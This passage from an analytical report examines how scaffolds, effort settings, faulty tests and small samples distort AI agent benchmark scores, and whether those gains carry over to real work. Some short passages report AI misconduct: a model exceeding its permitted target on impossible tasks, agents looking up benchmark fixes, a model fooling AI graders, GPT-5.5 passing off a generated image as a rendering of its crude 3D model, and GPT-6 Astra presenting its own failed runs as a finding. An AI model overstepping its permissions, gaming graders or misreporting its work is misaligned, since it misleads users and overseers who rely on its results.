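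| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Mowshowitz gives a slightly lower figure for Fable 5.2, 79%, which would still put it first on the standard scaffold.

The two set-ups differ mainly in what information the model retains. With the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary.

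OpenAI had complained about the standard scaffold in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated a sixth as many tokens.

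### Separating the new model from the new scaffold

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave the 99.9% score, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own software. Next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, the launch-page score looks like a gain of 92 points in less than two months.

However, the headline overstates the scaffold's contribution. The score on the standard scaffold rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the new model accounts for 55 points if the scaffold did not change between the two tests. The adapter adds another 37 points.

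The model's share of the gain depends on which change is counted first. On the public games, better memory raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points. If it added as much on the hidden games, the older model would score about 33% with the adapter, and the change of model would account for 67 of the 92 points. In either order, the model accounts for most of the gain, somewhere between 60% and 73%.

Among leading models, the scaffold affects the score more than the choice of model does. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score within 21 points of each other on the standard scaffold, and the adapters add 30 to 48 points to each. With the adapters, all three score close to the maximum, so the differences between them nearly disappear.

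### Scaffolds that let the model write code

Some scaffolds for the same benchmark do more than preserve memory. One, called PRO-LONG, let GPT-6 Astra run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

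Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the Strands scaffold, while the model's score on the official list is 30.16%. If both figures cover the same games, software alone raised an older model's score from well below GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score to almost 100%.

A good scaffold can also substantially raise a small model's score. In June, Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first mid-competition award for ARC-AGI-3 with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open-weight Qwen model, a single graphics card and nine hours of running time. Its agents test ideas about a game with short bursts of moves, then save the confirmed rules, the rejected ideas and any useful programs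 in files. But Frieder also compressed the model to fit the card and, in one selected entry, used weights trained further by reinforcement learning. He credits the result to many such choices together, so the scaffold doesn't account for the whole score.

Giving a model more software doesn't always improve its score. In the *AlphaDiana* experiments, the Kimi model solved more AIME questions per attempt without its coding tools than with them.

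### Effort, time limits and machines

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings in each scaffold. The costs are for the whole run, to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
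| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

On the standard scaffold, raising reasoning effort from low to max adds 45 points and cuts the cost by nearly a third, probably because a model that thinks more wastes fewer moves. With the adapter, effort hardly matters. The same test of reasoning effort could therefore give very different results in different scaffolds.

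The two published scores also come from different effort settings, max for the 62.7% and high for the 99.9%. The gap between the scaffolds is 36 points when both run at max effort and 80 points when both run at low effort.

The effort setting can also change how models rank. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at max effort, but when it runs one step lower, at xhigh, the leading models tie at 62, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The max setting that gives Fable its lead costs more than six times as much per task as GPT-6.2 Astra, according to ptd (2026) in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*.

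Testers also limit how long an agent can work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows an agent 50 turns for each business workflow in AutomationBench-AA and 20 minutes for each command in AA-Briefcase, the office-work test. The same limit can hurt some agents more than others. At high effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash lost most of its score on computer-use tasks because it used up its 20 steps, and a limit of 50 might have changed that result. CAISI's token budgets may likewise have lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score more than Opus 4.6's.

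The computer that runs the task can also affect the score. In early 2026, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different limits on memory and processing power, and the most generous limits gave a score 6 percentage points higher than the strictest. That difference is bigger than many of the gaps between competing models in the tables published when models launch. Under a strict limit, a brief rise in memory use can crash the agent's workspace. Generous limits also allow solutions that would otherwise fail, such as installing a large software package.

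Developers sometimes change the model and the software together. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company had updated Codex at the same time, so the figure combines both improvements. Customers would experience this combined speedup, but it doesn't show how much faster the model alone is.

### Tests that mark correct work wrong

Princeton's checked version of τ-bench's airline set drops 24 of the 50 original tasks because of errors. Suppose one agent solves 90% of the 26 sound tasks, another solves 70%, and both pass 20% of the faulty ones. Their scores on the full set would be

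$$0.52 \times 90\% + 0.48 \times 20\% \approx 56\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.52 \times 70\% + 0.48 \times 20\% = 46\%.$$

The errors halve the 20-point gap. They can also favour the worse agent. If the answer key requires a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, only an agent that breaks the policy passes.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs used throughout the comparisons of 2025 and 2026, has similar problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 for two reasons. Its audit of 138 tasks that its models often failed found that at least 59% had tests that rejected working repairs. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory, which is strong evidence of contamination.

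The 59% means that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, have faulty tests. It is not an estimate for the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks that its models found difficult. A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 84%. CAISI measured 89.6% for Claude Mythos Preview on 489 of the tasks, so the model must have passed some of the faulty tests. It could have guessed the missing details, perhaps from the style of the surrounding code, or it could have remembered them. We can't tell which from the score alone, and differences between models near the top may partly reflect how much each one remembers.

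### Found answers and fooled graders

An agent can also get the right answer by looking it up. When Sun and colleagues removed the project history that contained the real fixes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on SWE-bench Pro fell by 18 points. Unlike contamination, this problem doesn't require the model to have seen the fix in training, because a capable agent can find it during the test. Agents looked up fixes more often at higher effort, which made extra reasoning appear more useful than it was.

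OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If an ordinary benchmark failed to prevent this, the older model could gain points by breaking the rules, and comparing the two scores would understate the newer model's improvement.

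Grading by humans or AI brings other risks. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. He bases this on his own use of the model and other users' comments and gives no measurements, but it is a reason to be cautious about tests graded mostly by language models.

Final-state checks avoid this problem. In AutomationBench-AA, a program inspects the simulated business apps after the agent stops, so the agent can't improve its mark by writing a persuasive report. The program checks the agent's objectives and the guardrails, which are conditions that are true at the start and must stay true. Suppose the task is to email four customers with overdue bills and nobody else. An agent that emails only three of them gets 75% of the marks, but one that emails all four and also a customer who has paid gets 0 because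 it broke a guardrail.

These checks can still miss bad behaviour that leaves the right final state. An agent might guess which four customers owe money, or read private messages it had no reason to open. A guardrail also covers only the mistakes its designer thought of. Evaluators have to examine the trajectory to catch the rest, so METR looks for exploited flaws in its agents' runs, and Kapoor and colleagues searched the transcripts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

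Held-out tests guard against memorised answers. ARC Prize reports leading scores only on tasks that it keeps at least partly hidden, to reduce overfitting and contamination. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes only the fully private set as theoretically free from leakage. Hiding the tasks does not stop an agent from finding an answer in its workspace. Hiding them also makes errors harder to correct. Outsiders found the faults in τ-bench's airline tasks because those tasks were public, but nobody outside CAISI can examine PortBench in the same way.

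### Comparing two generations fairly

A fair comparison of an old and a new model needs the following steps:

1. Choose the tasks before seeing any results, remove faulty ones, and give both models exactly the same set.
2. Give both models the same machines, time limits and access to the internet.
3. Run both models in a common scaffold, then in the scaffold that each developer recommends. If possible, run the old model in the new model's scaffold as well.
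4. Run every task several times.
5. Test several effort settings and compare the scores at a similar cost.
6. Compare the models task by task, and read a sample of trajectories from both successes and failures.

The number of tasks limits what such a comparison can show. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so by the same formula as for AIME, a score of 60% from a single run has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/66}$, or about 6 points. The difference between two such scores, from models tested separately, has a standard error of 8.5 points. The gap would have to be about 17 points to stand out clearly from chance.

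Now suppose that two models score around 70% and the difference between them is 5 points. If each model attempts a separate sample of $n$ tasks, the usual 95% threshold requires

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.05^2} \approx 650$$

tasks per model. Even this is optimistic. With 650 tasks, a true gap of 5 points would pass the threshold only about half the time, because chance makes the measured gap smaller than the true one as often as it makes it larger. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 1,300 tasks per model.

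AutomationBench-AA, with 657 tasks, is by far the largest agentic test in the Intelligence Index. The others have between 66 and 132. AA-Briefcase has 91, but they belong to four projects and share many files, so a model that struggles with one project may fail a whole group of tasks. These 91 tasks therefore give less information than 91 unrelated tasks would.

Pairing, or testing both models on the same tasks, reduces the number of tasks needed. Tasks that both models solve or both fail don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose the new model alone solves 12.5% of the tasks and the old model alone solves 7.5%. The gap is still 5 points, but the variance of the difference per task is 0.20 − 0.05² ≈ 0.198, compared with 0.42 for separate samples. The required number of tasks falls from 650 to about 300, or from 1,300 to about 620 for an 80% chance of detection.

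Repeated runs help more when the comparison is paired. As with AIME, more runs reduce only the luck on individual attempts, but pairing removes much of the variance between tasks, since both models tend to find the same tasks hard. For two models $A$ and $B$ that each attempt $M$ tasks $N$ times, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left[\operatorname{Var}(\rho_A - \rho_B) + \frac{w_A + w_B}{N}\right],$$

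where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the models' true success rates on a task, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the average variances from luck on a single run. Here are the standard errors for 66 tasks if both models score about 60%, half of each model's variance comes from luck, and the gap between their success rates has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks:

| Runs per task | Separate samples | Same tasks, paired |
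|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 points | 6.5 points |
| 3 | 7.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 3.1 points |

Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times per task, so a paired analysis under these assumptions could detect a gap of about 8 or 9 points. Comparing the two published averages as if they came from separate samples would require a gap of 14 points. Most launch tables give only the averages, so readers can't do the paired analysis. Developers could solve this by publishing each model's result on every task without revealing the tasks.

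More runs can't fix a poor choice of tasks. If a benchmark contains only shopping and airline requests, a hundred runs will measure performance on those requests very precisely, but not on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu also cite Bjarnason and colleagues, who found that small reported improvements on SWE-bench Verified could be about as large as the noise in the evaluation.

### Is a common scaffold fair?

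ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which ARC-AGI-3 score better represents the model. ARC Prize's standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves note-taking to the model. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

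OpenAI objects that this interface is not neutral. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT and Codex both preserve. A scaffold that discards that reasoning tests the model under conditions its users rarely encounter. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests support OpenAI's explanation for it. On games that GPT-6 Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter, and runs were 3.7 times as fast overall.

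The standard scaffold seems to handicap some models more than others. It lowers Gemini 4 Argon's score by about 48 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by about 30, though Astra's true drop could be larger because scores can't exceed 100%. Fable 5.2 might lead on that scaffold because it is better at learning unfamiliar games, or because Claude models write better notes or lose less when a scaffold discards their reasoning. Testing Fable 5.2 with its own adapter would help separate these explanations, but only if the games were hard enough to keep its score below 100%.

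Using each developer's own scaffold also has problems, because the score then includes the developer's software engineering. A company could tune its scaffold to one benchmark until the score did little to predict performance on other work. OpenAI's two settings are a mild case, since they are general features that any customer can turn on. A scaffold with route-finding tools built for maze games would be much harder to defend as a test of the model.

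For someone choosing a product, the score with the developer's own scaffold is usually the better guide, because that is the scaffold they will use. Showing that one model is better than another also requires scores from a common scaffold. ARC Prize has decided to publish both scores with clear labels, which seems right. GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra in both scaffolds, but the 0.1-point gap with the adapter is too small to mean anything, so almost all the evidence of improvement on this benchmark comes from the common scaffold.

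## Do gains on agentic benchmarks carry over to real work?

Developers now present agentic scores as evidence that a model is useful, much as they once presented AIME scores. But a benchmark task is a simplified version of a job, even when the agent runs in the same scaffold that customers use, and agents usually do worse on real work than on tests. The evidence is more encouraging on whether newer models improve as quickly on real work as on benchmarks.

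### What the tests leave out

Most agentic tests give the agent one complete instruction and grade one result. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, found this in all three office and freelance benchmarks they reviewed. The agent can't ask the client to clarify the request or comment on a draft, and it doesn't have to fit its work to a company's policies or strategy. τ-bench does include a customer, but all its rules are written down and its records reset after every run, so a mistake in one run doesn't affect later ones.

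Coding benchmarks have a similar gap. OpenAI notes that bug reports and fixes in open-source projects often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. A benchmark turns each report and its fix into an isolated task.

Many standards at work are also unwritten. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's house style and asked it to design a graphic. The model produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch AI's designers drew a clean, simple one. A new employee would pick up the style after a few corrections, but models may not. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models showed little sign of learning from experience when they played the same complex board game repeatedly.

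Benchmark scores leave out the time spent checking a model's output. At work, someone has to read the code or open the spreadsheet before relying on it, and checking can take longer than doing the job.

### Developers with and without AI

METR tested whether AI speeds up real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They had worked on these projects for an average of five years and, when allowed to use AI, mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor Pro, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

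In one study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), even though the best models at the time could fix about half the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. People's impressions of how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

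In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the returning developers' estimate is more than two standard errors from the original 19% slowdown, so the change is probably not just luck.

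METR believes the true speedup was larger than it measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for two of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other eight. If she holds back those two, METR will measure no speedup for her.

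*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These speedups are modest, but they come from 2025 tools and an experiment that probably missed the tasks where AI helped most.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

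Code can pass a benchmark's tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. In a study METR (2026) published in March, four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers were not told which patches came from models.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste. They accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, so a passing AI patch was about 55% as likely to be accepted as a human one. The 68% is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches, and allowing for that would put the ratio somewhere between 46% and 69%. Even at the top of that range, nearly a third of the passing AI patches would fall short of the human standard.

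Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and better prompts might have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks.

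The study gives only weak evidence on whether progress carries over. Adjusted for the human baseline, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). The difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that were the best available at release, and it reversed in one of the three projects.

The newest model in the study came out in 2025. FrontierCode 2.0, the private coding test in Anthropic's November launch table, measures the same thing in current models, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on it.

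### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The projects include 3D models, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

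| Model | Automation rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Scale Labs |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Scale Labs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, partly because test conditions improved. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, and Brand and Burnham report that they had a limit of one hour. In the later tests described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

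A score of 41.3% still means that evaluators would reject nearly three in five projects. But the standard is demanding, and a second freelancer would presumably not score 100% either. The test is also too easy in one respect, because it excludes projects that require talking to the client.

The RLI also shows how hard it can be to check an AI's work. One project required GPT-5.5 to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The 3D model it built was crude, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. A client would have to open the 3D model to discover this. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge ranked the AI models well but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure.

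Longer projects were no harder for the agents than shorter ones. METR's time horizons depend on success falling as tasks get longer, so they don't describe this kind of work.

### Private code and ordinary office tasks

Contamination is less of a concern with private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) uses ten tasks from companies' own codebases. In one, the agent has to fix a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Businesses on the platform can set their own tax rate, use an outside tax service or collect no tax, and some customers are exempt regardless. A mistake in the real system would put the wrong tax on customers' invoices.

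Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2%, although it had solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in Sun and colleagues' tests. Some of the gap between those two results must come from differences in the tasks, and the private-code tasks may be harder. But GPT-6 Astra scored about twice as high as OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, so the improvement did carry over to private code.

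Each model attempted every task eight times, but there were only ten tasks. The standard error on Fable 5.1's score is at least 5 points, and about 15 if the model always solves some tasks and always fails the rest. Specific Labs has an interest in the result, because it licenses the code and low scores make private code look more valuable for testing. It also chose the tasks, and outsiders can't check whether they are typical.

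Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the marking scheme on average, but Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. In November, Hong repeated the exercise with six models, and none met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

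OpenAI's figures from its own research staff are also mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such company data with task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because METR's times come from people who are new to a project and the companies' presumably come from people who know it. But familiarity alone is unlikely to account for a factor of 33.

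### Where agents already save time

Agents now do some tasks well enough to take them over. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI has partly automated that task. Agents can also improve quickly at games with clear rules. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

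Many people also use AI in their work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years. According to METR's follow-up, Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes saved to projects on GitHub. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described researchers who used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people still set the priorities and judged the results.

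Adoption alone doesn't prove that AI saves time, since the developers in METR's first trial used it while it slowed them down. But some developers turn down paid work because they would have to do half of it without AI, so they have presumably found AI useful.

The largest claimed speedup comes from METR, which studied research inside Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America. This claim is also the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

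### Are checkable and open-ended tasks drawing apart?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A task is verifiable if somebody can check the result quickly and accurately. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, so they think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do the open-ended parts of the job. When they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

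Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at some tasks without improving slowly at them. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. In a test from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, models rate philosophical and other conceptual arguments, and their ratings are getting closer to experts’ ratings. Todd expects them to match the experts in early 2028 if the trend continues. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

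He also gives two reasons to expect such gains. The first is that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work when checking is slow, but take longer. The second is that skills models learn on easily checked tasks carry over to others. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

The two sides agree that models are worse at open-ended work but disagree about the trend, which rejected papers from one round of tests can't show. The apparent trend also depends on the scale used. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 50% to 90% on verifiable tasks and from 5% to 30% on open-ended ones. The gap grows from 45 to 60 percentage points, but the odds of success rise by similar factors, about ninefold on verifiable tasks and eightfold on open-ended ones.

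Scores on the RLI rose quickly even though its projects need human judges, which supports Todd on this question. His claim that skills carry over is less secure, because DeepSeek found that training on coding and search did not help with unfamiliar tools. Most of Todd's examples also come with a clear brief and a score, so they may be weak evidence about work in which the agent has to decide what is worth doing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, which should provide better evidence.

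### Reviewed and unsupervised work

A simple calculation supports Rabanser and colleagues' view that agents need to be more reliable when nobody reviews their work. Suppose a job takes a person $H$ minutes, an agent succeeds with probability $p$, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes $C$ minutes. If the reviewer catches every failure and then does the job by hand, the average time is

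$$C + (1-p)H.$$

The agent saves time whenever $C$ is less than $pH$. If nobody reviews the work and each failure costs $L$ minutes to put right, the average cost is $(1-p)L$, ignoring the short time it takes to give the instruction. For a one-hour job and an agent that succeeds 70% of the time:

| How people use the agent | Average cost per job |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes of instructions and checking | 28 minutes |
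| 45 minutes of instructions and checking | 63 minutes |
| No review, failures cost ten minutes | 3 minutes |
| No review, failures cost ten hours | 180 minutes |

The agent cuts the time by more than half when its work is quick to check, and it would still save time at a success rate of only 20%. If checking is slow, using the same agent takes longer than doing the job by hand, which may partly explain the developers' slowdown in METR's first trial.

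Without review, the time lost to each failure matters most. If a failure wastes ten hours, the agent has to succeed more than 90% of the time to be worth using, and if it wastes 100 hours, more than 99%. Real reviewers also miss some failures. If the reviewer in the first row overlooks one failure in ten, and each missed failure wastes ten hours, the average rises from 28 minutes to about 44.

Raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 70% can therefore make it much more useful when people review its work, without making it safe to use unsupervised. An airline could have such an agent draft rebookings for staff to approve, as long as they can check each draft quickly. If the agent cancelled tickets by itself, three in ten customers would get the wrong result.
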